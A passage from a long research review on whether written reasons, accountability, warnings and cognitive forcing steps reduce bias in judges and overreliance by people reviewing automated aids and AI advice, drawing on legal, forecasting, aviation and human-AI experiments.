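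The judges who decided first wrote their reasons on the next page, too late to change their decisions, so their 32% doesn't show that writing afterwards did harm. They were more confident than the judges who wrote first, at 69% compared with 56%. Liu suggests that they were rationalising, and had convinced themselves by defending a decision they had already made. But in the robbery experiment, judges who wrote nothing were about as confident. A simpler reading is that writing first lowers confidence and writing afterwards doesn't change it.

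Liu counted full compensation as the better decision because the law required it. Others might think the judges who reduced the award were being fair. *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* (2025), by Katz and Zamir, reports four preregistered experiments on hard cases, in which applying the formal rule would be unfair to someone. They tested whether having to give reasons makes people less willing to depart from the rule. They also examined whether a precedent that bent the rule in a hard case affects the decision in a later easy one, whether a precedent that followed the rule in an easy case affects a later hard one, and how giving reasons changes either effect. According to a summary of the research in Bar-Ilan University's *judicial decision making*, judges who gave written justifications tended to take a more formalistic approach, in line with legal norms, and to rely less on their own sense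 of fairness.

Liu's motorcycle case had the same result. Following rules more closely would help in some kinds of AI review. A rule defines what counts as a valid emissions figure, so a reviewer who sticks to it will make fewer mistakes. But it may cause mistakes in content moderation. Suppose an AI system flags a post that quotes a slur to condemn it, and the policy bans the word. A moderator who has to justify her decision in writing may wrongly accept the flag because citing the ban is easier than defending an exception.

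### What judges leave out

Judges swayed by an improper influence rarely mention it in their reasons. Liu describes an experiment by Spamann and Klöhn in which judges were more likely to convict an unsympathetic defendant than a sympathetic one. The judges wrote their reasons after reaching a verdict, and they discussed precedent and policy but never the defendant's character.

In *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, Liu and Li (2019) ran experiments with serving Chinese judges. They first confirmed that legally irrelevant facts could sway decisions, then examined how the judges justified them. Judges interpreted legal standards and concepts to suit their conclusion, argued about whether a law applied, found or denied that one thing had caused another or that someone could have foreseen it, and drew different conclusions from the same facts.

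In the robbery case, a judge who disliked the driver could write that the robbery had ended when the men fled, so she had no attack left to defend herself against. One who liked her could instead write that it continued for as long as she could still catch them. Either opinion would read like ordinary legal reasoning, and a colleague who saw only the opinion could not tell that the bribe had influenced it.

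Judges sometimes leave a sensible influence out of their written reasons. Chinese judges are not allowed to cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, and in surveys most have said that precedent plays at most a marginal part. But in an experiment by Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2021), precedent seemed to influence their decisions significantly. The judges spent more time reading earlier cases than statutes and usually read the cases first, but rarely mentioned them. What people write depends partly on what they think a written reason is allowed to contain. A reviewer of AI outputs is unlikely to write "the AI sounded sure" in a field headed "what the source says", even if that is why she accepted a figure.

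These findings and Liu's result that writing reduces bias can both be true. In the robbery case, judges who wrote first and knew about the bribe still gave somewhat longer sentences than those who didn't know. Writing may remove much of a bias and still let judges explain whatever remains in a respectable way. Liu and Li were studying how judges defend biased decisions, and their results don't show that writing made those decisions worse. But they do mean that a manager can't tell whether a form is working just by reading the completed forms, and has to compare the decisions with the right answers.

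### Reasons for and against in Swedish courts

Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues (2018) tested a similar prompt in *Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts*, but found little bias to correct, whereas the biases in the Chinese experiments were strong. They wrote to all 667 professional judges in Sweden's municipal courts, of whom 239 took part. They also recruited 372 lay judges, who have no legal training and whom regional parliaments elect to sit alongside a professional judge.

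Each judge read about a man charged with assault who claimed self-defence. One witness had recently served two years in prison for illegal possession of weapons and arms trafficking. Judges were asked how far that should count against the witness's credibility, and chose one of four answers from "not at all" to "strongly". Some first had to write reasons why the conviction would affect his credibility and reasons why it would not. The rest answered straight away.

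| | Professional, no reasons | Professional, reasons | Lay, no reasons | Lay, reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not relevant | 76% | 79% | 63% | 61% |
| Somewhat relevant | 20% | 21% | 30% | 30% |
| Clearly or strongly relevant | 5% | 0% | 7% | 8% |

None of the 96 professional judges who wrote reasons gave the most extreme answers, that the conviction counted clearly or strongly against the witness, while seven of the 143 who wrote nothing did. Zenker and colleagues estimate an 87% probability that the prompt reduced the weight professionals gave to the conviction, which they call weak evidence. For lay judges the probability was 38%, so the prompt was slightly more likely to have made them harsher, if it had any effect. The researchers describe the main result as inconclusive.

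Even the small effect among professionals may not come from the prompt. Zenker and colleagues left out anyone in the reasons group who hadn't written any, and far fewer professionals returned the longer questionnaire than the shorter one. The judges who wrote reasons may therefore have already been more careful people. There was also no agreed right answer, so the researchers could only infer a bias from a difference between the groups. And since three quarters of the professionals already thought the conviction irrelevant, there was little bias for the prompt to correct.

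Lay judges gave the conviction more weight than professional judges did, with or without the prompt, so they had more room to improve. Both groups typically gave the same reasons. The reason for counting the conviction was that the witness had shown he was willing to break the law. The reasons against were that the earlier crime was unrelated, or that he was now testifying under oath. The prompt evidently got lay judges to produce objections, but this didn't change their answers. Perhaps they couldn't tell which reasons deserved more weight. A reviewer would have the same problem if they could fill in the field for contrary evidence but didn't know the reporting rules well enough to tell a serious objection from a trivial one.

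### A few sentences or a calculation

American government agencies must also give reasons for the regulations they make, and since the 1980s presidents have required them to weigh the costs and benefits of major ones. *Do Administrative Procedures Fix Cognitive Biases?* (Chen and Libgober, 2023) compared simple versions of these two requirements in three experiments. The participants were members of the American public rather than officials, because the design needed thousands of people.

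In the reason-giving exercise, people explained their attitude to a policy in a few sentences. In the cost-benefit exercise, they worked through a guided calculation. For a highway bill, for example, they stated what they would pay to shorten a trip by half an hour, multiplied that amount by the number of trips, and subtracted the cost of the project. They were free to ignore the result. Some people did one exercise before choosing, some did both, and some did neither.

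The highway experiment, with 4,679 participants, tested party loyalty. People were about 30 percentage points more likely to support the bill when they read that it came from their own party than when they read that it came from the other. The calculation cut that gap by 10.9 points, while giving reasons had almost no effect on it.

The results of the other two experiments were less one-sided. In one, 1,975 people chose between a safe and a risky response to a disease, and describing the results as deaths rather than lives saved raised the share choosing the risky response by 28 percentage points. The calculation reduced this framing effect by 9.5 points and giving reasons reduced it by 4.4, but only the first reduction was statistically significant. Most of the benefit came from people who did both exercises. In the other experiment, 1,171 people considered a crop insurance scheme that would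 create either 500 or 2,500 jobs. Without either exercise, they supported both versions about equally. Giving reasons raised support for the 2,500-job version by 10 points relative to the 500-job version, a borderline result, and the calculation raised it by about 5 points, which could be chance.

Participants in the highway experiment already had a side. Chen and Libgober suggest that an open request for reasons let them use any vague argument that suited their party, while the calculation drew their attention to what the road would achieve. This fits the worry that people use an open text box to defend what they already think, and it supports prompts that ask for something specific. Many participants got the sums wrong, but the calculation reduced party bias among them at least as much as among those who got them right. It seems to have helped by making people consider particular quantities.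 For scope, however, only people whose sums were consistent seemed to benefit. Both patterns are uncertain because the subgroups were small.

The closest evidence on officials comes from politicians, and it is less favourable. Chen and Libgober cite Christensen and Moynihan (2020), who found that asking politicians to justify their judgements worsened their motivated reasoning, which is the tendency to reason towards a conclusion one already prefers. The researchers suspected that experienced politicians were good at finding other considerations that let them dismiss inconvenient data.

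### A form for diagnosis

Doctors resemble reviewers of AI outputs more closely than judges do, because a diagnosis is usually right or wrong. The medical-education researchers Sílvia Mamede and Henk Schmidt developed a procedure for doctors called structured reflection, which is more specific than any prompt in the legal experiments. In an invented case, a patient arrives coughing and short of breath, and the doctor first thinks of pneumonia.

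She first lists the findings that support pneumonia, which are the cough and the breathlessness. Next she lists the findings against it, which are the sudden onset of symptoms and the swelling in one calf. Then she lists what she would expect to find with pneumonia but hasn't found, such as a fever. Finally she names other diagnoses that could explain the case, such as a blood clot in the lung, and makes the same lists for each before deciding which fits best.

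The third list is unusual because it makes the doctor work out what else she should find if her diagnosis is right, and then look for it. A doctor who considers only the findings in front of her will see the cough and stop. The emissions reviewer could likewise work out that the column heading would say 2020 if the figure were right, and then see that it doesn't. The fourth list gives the doctor a rival diagnosis to test, which a simple request for objections also doesn't do. None of the prompts given to judges included a list of missing findings, so the legal experiments can't show how much that list adds or whether the whole procedure improves diagnosis.

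Structured reflection also differs from telling doctors to slow down or beware of bias, because a general warning doesn't identify which finding to look for. Slowing down may have been enough for the judges in the robbery case, who had an irrelevant feeling to set aside, but a doctor who has missed a blood clot needs a better hypothesis.

Some medical judgements may also be hard to put into words. Liu notes studies in which deliberating or giving reasons made people worse at aesthetic tasks or less satisfied with their choices, but argues that judges' work is analytical enough to avoid this problem. Recognising a tumour by its look may be closer to the aesthetic tasks. Asking a radiologist to justify that impression in writing could lead her to trust the features she can describe more than those she can't.

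### When written reasons help

The best-supported finding from these experiments is that it matters when people write their reasons. Twice as many judges followed the law in the motorcycle case when they wrote before deciding as when they wrote afterwards. But a reviewer can form a view as soon as she sees the AI's figure, so having her write reasons before she can accept it may still be too late.

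The experiments by Liu and by Zenker and colleagues give only limited support for requiring contrary evidence. Liu's prompt in the robbery case asked for reasons on both sides, but a delay alone reduced the gap in sentences just as much. Zenker and colleagues also asked for both sides and found little effect. Neither experiment compared a two-sided prompt with a one-sided one, the comparison that form designers most need. A study of car experts by Mussweiler and colleagues (2000), which Liu describes, offers some indirect support. Experts who had to discuss reasons against a suggested price were less influenced by it in their own valuations. Their task was close to reviewing an AI output because they had already been given someone else's answer, though they discussed their reasons instead of writing them.

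Whether contrary evidence helps also depends on what the decider knows. The car experts knew enough about prices to recognise a good objection, while the Swedish lay judges could write objections but may not have known how to use them. But knowledge doesn't always help, because people can also use it to make better excuses. Liu and Li's judges used their legal training to justify biased decisions, and the politicians apparently used their experience in the same way.

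The difference may be that the car experts had no obvious stake in the suggested price, while the politicians had a side. If so, a reviewer who understands the reporting rules and doesn't care whether the AI is right should benefit most from a form. If she mainly wants to finish the batch, the same knowledge will help her justify accepting every output.

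## Does expecting to answer for a decision reduce reliance on automation?

A supervisor, an auditor, an appeal court or someone else usually reads a written justification. If a review form improves decisions, the cause may therefore be the writing itself or the reviewer's knowledge that someone will read it. Psychologists study the second possibility as accountability, which here means expecting to explain or defend a judgement to someone else. The experiments with automated aids tested the effect of that expectation, or something close to it, but none was designed to measure what written reasons add. Anonymous discussion made no detectable difference to Liu's judges, but it was a weak test of accountability because nobody could have asked a particular judge to explain herself.

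### Conforming, self-criticism and defence

The psychologist Philip Tetlock argued that the effects of accountability depend on what people know about their audience and whether they have already taken a position. He assumed that people avoid mental effort when they can. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) set out and tested this theory in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*.

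Suppose the emissions reviewer hasn't yet decided whether to accept the figure of 4,310 tonnes. If she knows what her reader thinks of the AI system, the easiest course is to agree with him, which Tetlock called the acceptability heuristic. If she doesn't know his views, she has to imagine what a critic might object to and address it in advance, which Tetlock called preemptive self-criticism. But if she has already accepted the figure, changing her mind would make her look weak or careless, so she spends most of her effort justifying her decision, which is known as defensive bolstering.

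The theory was meant to explain why earlier findings seemed to conflict. Negotiators who have to justify a deal to their own side, which usually wants them to be tough, find it harder to reach a compromise. But in several of Tetlock's own experiments, people who expected to justify their views relied less on first impressions and were less overconfident. In a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw, decision-makers put the most money into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board.

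In the 1989 experiment, 325 people gave their opinions on capital punishment, affirmative action, university tuition and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some believed their answers were anonymous. The others expected to explain their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. Some of them had learned that this person was liberal, some that the person was conservative, and some had learned nothing about the person's views. About half of the participants spent five minutes writing down their thoughts on each issue before rating the policies, and the rest wrote their thoughts afterwards.

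The researchers scored the thoughts for "integrative complexity". Someone who wrote only that capital punishment is barbaric, whatever the crime, got the lowest score. Someone who mentioned both terrible crimes and the risk of executing an innocent person scored higher, and someone who worked out how to weigh one against the other scored higher still.

The results supported all three predictions. People moved their stated opinions towards those of a known audience. Their thinking was most complex when they didn't know the audience's views and wrote before taking a stand. Those who had to answer for a stand they had already taken mostly wrote in its defence.

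That agrees with Liu's finding that judges who wrote before deciding reached different verdicts from those who wrote afterwards. It also shows that people who wrote after taking a position used their writing to defend themselves, even though Tetlock and colleagues had told both groups about the conversation before anyone took a position.

The experiment is less certain evidence about accuracy, because political opinions can't be checked against a correct answer, and a person can think about an emissions figure in a complex way and still get it wrong. The participants' written thoughts were also confidential, and only their ratings were supposed to go to the other person. Someone else will read what a reviewer writes on her form, which gives her more reason to leave out her doubts.

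### When accountability helps

Lerner and Tetlock reviewed research on accountability in 1999. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, a master's thesis on automation (Wilkins, 2019), reports their finding that accountability usually helped most when people learned of it before deciding and didn't know the views of the people they would answer to.

Reviewers may need to know that they are accountable before they see the evidence, not just before they decide. A summary of Tetlock's 1985 review, *Accountability*, describes his study of a murder trial, in which people who expected to justify their judgement were less inclined to fit the evidence to a theory, but only if they knew this before seeing the evidence. The first evidence that most reviewers see is the AI's answer. If the emissions reviewer learns only on opening her form that an auditor will read it,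 she may already have read the table with 4,310 in mind.

The condition about the audience is harder to meet because, as Wilkins points out, people in most workplaces know who will judge them and roughly what those people think. A reviewer who has worked for the same manager for a year knows whether that manager is proud of the new AI system.

More careful thought doesn't always improve judgement. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter on intelligence analysts, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) list benefits of accountability, such as closer attention to evidence against a hypothesis, but also harms. In some experiments, accountable people were more easily distracted by evidence of little value, or more readily persuaded by reasoning that only looked sound. In others, they avoided risk and ambiguity rather indiscriminately.

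Both kinds of harm could affect a reviewer. If she expects questions, she may feel she has to mention everything she noticed, and then give too much weight to an odd footnote that has no bearing on the figure. She may also reject more outputs, right and wrong alike, if rejecting seems safer. That would shift her criterion without making her better at telling wrong outputs from right ones. In an office where the AI is the official tool, accepting may be safer, and the same caution would make her accept more.

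### Answering for the process or for the result

Reviewers can be held accountable for whether a decision was right (outcome accountability) or for how they reached it (process accountability). Most researchers on judgement long preferred process accountability. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates argued in 1996 that outcome accountability gives people a reason to do well but no guidance on how, comparing it to shouting at a baseball batter to get a hit. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) cites their work, in which people judged the attitudes of others, among the evidence that outcome accountability can make thinking less complex.

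Chang and colleagues doubted that this would hold outside short laboratory sessions, where people have little chance to learn from their mistakes. They randomly assigned more than a thousand volunteers in a forecasting tournament to process accountability, outcome accountability, a mixture of the two, or neither. Over ten months, the volunteers could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether Russia would annex more Ukrainian territory before 2015. They gave probabilities, which they could explain in writing and update until the question was settled.

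The researchers judged the process group on how well it used a set of guidelines, such as checking how often comparable events had happened before. The outcome group got the same guidelines but was judged only on the accuracy of its forecasts. Taken together, the accountable groups forecast more accurately than the group with no accountability. Outcome accountability improved accuracy more than process accountability did, and the gap grew over time. A mixture of the two also produced more accurate forecasts than process accountability alone.

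Forecasters under process accountability, who had to explain their thinking, shared knowledge more effectively, and the people who read what they shared became more accurate. A review form might work the same way. A reviewer who reads a colleague's entry, such as "column heading: 2019", may learn to check column headings, even if writing the entry didn't help the colleague.

These forecasters weren't checking anyone else's answers, and the tournament suited outcome accountability because every question eventually had an answer. Most reviewers never find out which of their decisions were wrong. If nobody looks up the true emissions figure, a reviewer who was told she would be judged on accuracy can't be, and she can't learn from her mistakes.

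Both process and outcome accountability can distort behaviour. Tetlock and Mellers report a concern that process accountability can become a ritual in which people focus on looking rigorous to their superiors. For outcome accountability, they give the example of the food company H. J. Heinz, which paid division managers bonuses only if earnings rose each year. The managers produced steady growth by adjusting shipment dates and paying early for services, at a cost to the company. Similarly, a reviewer judged by her accuracy score could raise it by choosing easy outputs, and one judged by her reasons could write good reasons for whatever she had decided.

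### Students and pilots with an automated aid

None of the experiments described so far involved a machine's advice. The earliest tests that did came from a group around Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, who studied automated aids in simulated flight. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, distinguishes two kinds of error. An omission error happens when a person misses a problem because the aid failed to report it. A commission error happens when a person follows the aid's instruction without checking it, or despite better evidence. Commission errors more closely match overreliance.

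The report describes an experiment that shows how large these errors could be when participants were not held accountable. Eighty students kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. Skitka told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and other instruments were always right. In 100 events, the aid failed to report six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

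| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 that the aid failed to report | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Correct responses, of the 88 where the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses, of all 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid improved overall performance but accounted for nearly all the omission errors, since students without it rarely missed those events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about four times out of six. Only one student never followed a wrong instruction, and nearly a quarter followed every one. On average, students underestimated the aid's accuracy, thinking it gave correct instructions 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%.

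Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that students made fewer errors of both kinds on the same task when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. This is the most encouraging result for the idea that an expected reader reduces overreliance, but the study tested only the expectation of having to answer. The errors were also unusually easy to catch, because students could get the right answer by glancing at the gauges and needed only a reason to look. A reviewer with a figure from the wrong year is in nearly the same position, but one who doesn't understand the reporting rule needs more than a reason to look.

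Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation bias*, had professional pilots of highly automated aircraft fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making some pilots accountable had no significant effect on performance. The researchers then compared pilots by how accountable they said they felt. Those who felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments, and they made fewer errors.

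The link between feeling accountable and checking instruments does not establish that the feeling makes pilots check more. Nobody assigned the feeling at random, and the researchers looked for the link only after the main comparison had shown no effect. Conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check their instruments. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, an abstract from 1996, reports the same link for students as well as commercial pilots, though the pilots were probably the same people as in this study. Holding pilots accountable in the experiment may have had no effect because they already answer for everything they do in a cockpit, as many professional reviewers do for their work.

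Mosier and colleagues also found that when the pilots described how they had made their decisions, they were likely to remember cues that they had expected to see but that had not been there. A pilot can honestly recall a warning light that never came on. The same error could occur on any form that asks what the reviewer checked. The emissions reviewer could honestly write "year checked" when she hadn't checked it, because she usually does. A manager would take the entry as evidence of a check that never happened, which is another reason to have the reviewer copy out the column heading.

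A later student experiment is consistent with the one from 2000. Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, gave 52 students a simulated combat task in which an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time helped them identify targets. Students with the worse aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable. The four groups would have had only about 13 students each, so the difference may have shrunk or may have become too small to detect. An aid that is wrong 40% of the time also gives people plenty of reason to check it whether or not they are accountable, while reviewers of a good AI system see errors much less often.

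Wilkins asked whether the effect needs an authority figure in the room. Forty people played a computer game in which they could share resources with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and half believed nobody was collecting data. The groups differed in how much they shared and in their own and the partner's scores. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021) appears to describe the same experiment, and reports that people who expected to justify their strategy shared more and took more time.

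The partner's advice couldn't be wrong in the way an AI output can, so this result is weak evidence about overreliance. The groups did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their actions, which was Wilkins's measure of accountability. As with the pilots, telling people that someone would question them did not necessarily make them feel more accountable.

### Recruiters, officials and users of AI advice

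Organisations often remind people that the decision is theirs, which is easier than arranging for someone to read their justifications. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of reminder in *Check the box!*. Participants selected job applicants using a dashboard that showed an AI system's assessments. Some received only general information about the system, some also learned that it could make errors, and others learned that they were responsible for the decision.

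Kupfer and colleagues expected both the message about errors and the message about responsibility to make participants check more, but only the one about errors did. Participants who checked more also chose more suitable applicants, but this is a correlation, and careful people may be better at both.

Tetlock's account makes the result less surprising. Responsibility is an obligation, while accountability means being ready to explain oneself to somebody. A person who is told that the decision is hers, but expects no questions about it, has no reason to prepare for criticism. The experiment therefore tested neither written reasons nor an expected reader, and it doesn't show that accountability fails. It does suggest that putting "you are responsible for this decision" at the top of a form won't achieve much, and that a warning such as "this system sometimes reports the wrong year" might help,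 though it could also just make reviewers more suspicious.

One worry in government is that officials follow an algorithm when its advice suits their prejudices. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands, each with 605 to 1,345 participants. People were generally willing to override an algorithm when other evidence contradicted it, but they followed its advice more readily when it matched an ethnic stereotype.

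A reviewer who stops searching when the advice agrees with what she already believed will pass many tests of automation bias, because in other cases she does look for more information and reject advice. Asking for written reasons might not reveal the problem, since she can cite the algorithm's advice as a respectable reason for a decision she already wanted to make, much as the judges who disliked the robbed driver could cite the law of self-defence.

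The third experiment, with civil servants, found no selective adherence. It took place after a scandal in which the Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm to handle benefits. Alon‐Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more aware of discrimination by algorithms. It may also have made them more afraid of having to explain a discriminatory decision, which would be a form of accountability. Comparing the experiments can't separate these explanations or rule out other differences between civil servants and other people.

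In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat propose to repeat the earlier study and tell a randomly chosen group, before they decide, that they will be accountable. Lerner and Tetlock recommended this timing. The paper gives a hypothesis and a design but no results, so it isn't evidence for either side.

More recent work on AI advice has varied the reward for accuracy. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people could answer questions or decline to. Access to an AI's advice almost eliminated their willingness to decline, even though the advice was usually wrong. Without a reward for accuracy, people with the AI answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up correct answers for the AI's wrong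 ones. Rewarding accuracy made people rely on the AI less and override it more often.

The paper compares this result with the effect that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found. A reward for accuracy resembles outcome accountability, but participants did not expect to explain their decisions. Because the advice was usually wrong, they would also have gained by overriding it at random. The result shows that people defer less to AI advice when they have something at stake, but not whether they become better at choosing when to defer.

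### A reader who wants the output accepted

In most of these experiments, participants either had no reader or didn't know the reader's preference about the machine. A reviewer at work is more likely to know what her reader prefers. Suppose the manager who reads the emissions forms also chose the AI system, and has told his superiors that it is 98% accurate. Each rejection is then slight evidence that he was wrong. The reviewer hasn't yet decided about the 4,310, but she knows that accepting it will cause no trouble, and by Tetlock's account she will drift towards accepting it without much thought. When she then gives her reasons on the form, she will be defending a decision she has already made.

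The form may then do more harm than a plain accept button, because it leaves a signed statement that the figure is right, not just a click. If a colleague questions the figure a week later, the reviewer has that statement to defend. In the experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, participants who stated their position first had committed themselves to only a few ratings, but they still used their writing to justify those ratings.

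A manager who cares mainly about speed could have the same effect even if he has no opinion about the AI. If he counts completed forms per hour, a reviewer learns that he won't ask about an acceptance but may ask why a rejection held up the batch. She therefore needs a much better argument for rejecting than for accepting, and will look harder for evidence to support the decision she expects to be questioned about. She will just write "none" in the field for contrary evidence.

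Fear of blame can increase reliance on automation. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) describes a worry among ethicists that officials will follow algorithms too closely because they expect punishment if they depart from a recommendation and turn out to be wrong. An official who followed the algorithm can say that she used the approved tool. Similarly, intelligence analysts who depend on politicians' approval may shade their reports to suit them. Tetlock and Mellers also warn that analysts who answer only to one another may start to write only for each other.

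Reviewers who know that their reader distrusts AI would presumably reject more correct outputs. In signal-detection terms, a reader with known views should mainly shift the criterion (how readily reviewers accept outputs), while a reader whose views are unknown is more likely to improve d′ (how well reviewers tell right outputs from wrong ones). This prediction follows from Tetlock's theory, but none of the experiments with automated aids tested it. To test it, researchers could give reviewers the same form and the same mixture of right and wrong outputs, and tell some that the reader favours the AI, some that the reader distrusts it, and some nothing about the reader's views.

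## Do steps that force people to think help them catch wrong AI advice?

To test structured justifications directly, researchers would have a random half of reviewers write reasons before each decision about an AI output, then count how many wrong and how many right outputs each half rejects. In the experiments described here, researchers instead interrupted people, warned them or asked them questions. Some experiments had people write something, but none compared reviewers who gave written reasons with reviewers who didn't. The experiments can still show whether other thinking steps make people better at telling wrong advice from right, or only less willing to accept any advice.

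### Carbohydrates on a plate

The experiment that later researchers most often build on comes from *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). Online workers saw photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. They made both choices from lists of about ten, so random guessing would get both right about 1% of the time.

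The researchers set a simulated AI to give wrong advice on a quarter of the meals. In those cases, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and recommended replacing something that contained few carbohydrates. Participants could catch the mistake by looking at the plate.

Some participants saw the advice immediately, along with an AI explanation that listed the ingredients the AI had recognised and four possible replacements, with the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour for each. One version also showed the AI's confidence when it was low. Other participants got the same advice and explanation with one of three cognitive forcing steps: clicking a button to see the advice, making their own choice before seeing it, or waiting 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image. Another group had no AI. The analysis covered 199 people, each of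 whom tried two designs, with twelve scored meals in each.

| Share of correct answers | No AI | Plain explanations | Forcing steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Whole swap correct, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Whole swap correct, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When the AI was wrong, people with plain explanations chose its mistaken ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people with a forcing step. This is the drop in overreliance the experiment is known for. For the whole swap, the rate fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be chance. People with a forcing step still did much worse on these meals than people who had no AI. The steps undid a little less than half of the harm that the AI's wrong advice did to people's ability to find the right ingredient.

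### More discerning or only warier?

Accuracy over all the meals was about the same with and without the forcing steps. People may just have become less willing to take the AI's advice, with losses on the meals where it was right offsetting gains on the meals where it was wrong.

As a rough estimate from the averages, people seem to have rejected about 28% of the AI's correct ingredients with plain explanations and about 33% with a forcing step. Their rejections of wrong ingredients rose from 36% to 52%. That would raise d′, which measures how well they told the two apart, from about 0.2 to about 0.5. On this estimate, people became warier overall but also somewhat better at spotting wrong ingredients. However, the averages are rounded, and the five-point difference on correct ingredients may be chance.

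The choices people made after rejecting a wrong ingredient are better evidence. The share of correct choices rose from 8% to 27%, while the share of other wrong choices stayed at about a quarter (27% and 26%). If people had only become suspicious, many of the extra rejections would have ended in some other wrong choice, so most of those who stopped following the AI must have looked at the plate.

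Whether that is worth having depends on how often the AI is wrong. When the AI was wrong on one meal in four, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. If it were wrong on one meal in twenty, the same rates would leave people with about four fewer correct answers in every hundred, provided the loss on correct advice is real. Reviewers of a good AI system are much closer to the lower error rate.

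It's also unclear which step reduced overreliance. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three steps, which may have worked in different ways. People who never clicked the button had no advice to follow, so some of the fall in overreliance may come from people ignoring the AI rather than judging it better.

The 30-second wait also differed from the delays that didn't help people solving puzzles online, in that it came before the advice, while participants could see the photograph. This gave them time to form their own opinion. A greyed-out accept button, by contrast, makes reviewers wait after they have seen the AI's answer.

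### Who benefited and who minded

Buçinca and colleagues asked participants how much they enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, and split them into a high and a low half. The forcing steps raised the high group's share of fully correct swaps on the misleading meals from 2% to 11%, a statistically significant gain. The low group's share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. The researchers worry that such steps could widen the gap between people who enjoy effortful thinking and people who don't.

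The evidence for this is weak. As with the Chinese judges, a significant result in one group but not the other doesn't show that the groups differ. On the simpler measure of finding the ingredient, both halves improved significantly and by similar amounts, from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low one.

The paper's direct comparison only weakly supports its other well-known conclusion, that people like these designs least when they help most. On five-point scales, participants rated the forcing designs more complex than plain explanations (2.95 against 2.64), but they found the task no harder. They also rated the forcing designs slightly lower for trust and for wanting to use the system, but neither difference was significant.

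The conclusion rests mainly on correlations, in which people who trusted or liked their design more did worse when the AI was wrong. But people who trust an AI are likely to follow it more, so this correlation might appear with any design. The clearest drop was among the half of participants who enjoy thinking more, whose average trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56 with a forcing step, while the other half's stayed at 3.93. Perhaps those who enjoy thinking would have thought about the meal anyway and resented being made to.

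### What the steps did not ask for

The three steps were pressing a button, making a first guess and waiting. None had participants write a reason or consider why the AI might be wrong. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) nevertheless describe the experiment as showing that people overrelied less when they had to consider why a suggestion might be wrong. They also write that forcing steps have reduced overreliance by making users express reasons for accepting or rejecting advice, and give this experiment as their example.

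The confusion may come from medicine. As background, Buçinca and colleagues mention that doctors use forcing steps such as checklists or a requirement to rule out an alternative diagnosis. These steps require some content, which makes them closer to a structured justification, but the experiment did not test them.

### Warnings and hints in the advice

Organisations can add a warning to an AI system very cheaply, and it interrupts people less than a forcing step does. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research on whether people notice when an AI adviser gives them false information. They separate scepticism (realising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect the decision). Nearly all the studies they reviewed measured reliance, but few measured scepticism or verification.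 When a study reports that people relied less on wrong answers, it is therefore often unclear whether they checked those answers.

General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects in the review. In one experiment, medical students who saw the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes took its diagnostic advice about as much as students who saw no notice. In another, information about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but no better at telling its errors from its correct claims, since the false claims they read influenced them as much as before.

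More specific information worked better. Cabrera and colleagues told people where an AI system tended to fail. According to Blanchard and colleagues, this helped people in three different kinds of task to detect errors and to rely on the AI appropriately, following it when it was right and not when it was wrong. That favours warning the emissions reviewer specifically about wrong years over telling her that AI can make mistakes.

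Bo and colleagues, whose experiment is also in the review, altered the advice itself. Using law-school admission questions and numerical estimates, they compared a disclaimer, highlighting, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. The last is a kind of forcing step because the user has to work out what the advice supports, but it doesn't make her look outside the advice. If she follows faulty reasoning to its end, she will arrive at the AI's wrong answer and may feel that she got there herself. They measured appropriate reliance as well as overreliance, which matters because a disclaimer could reduce overreliance just by putting people off all advice.

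### Asking what a plan takes for granted

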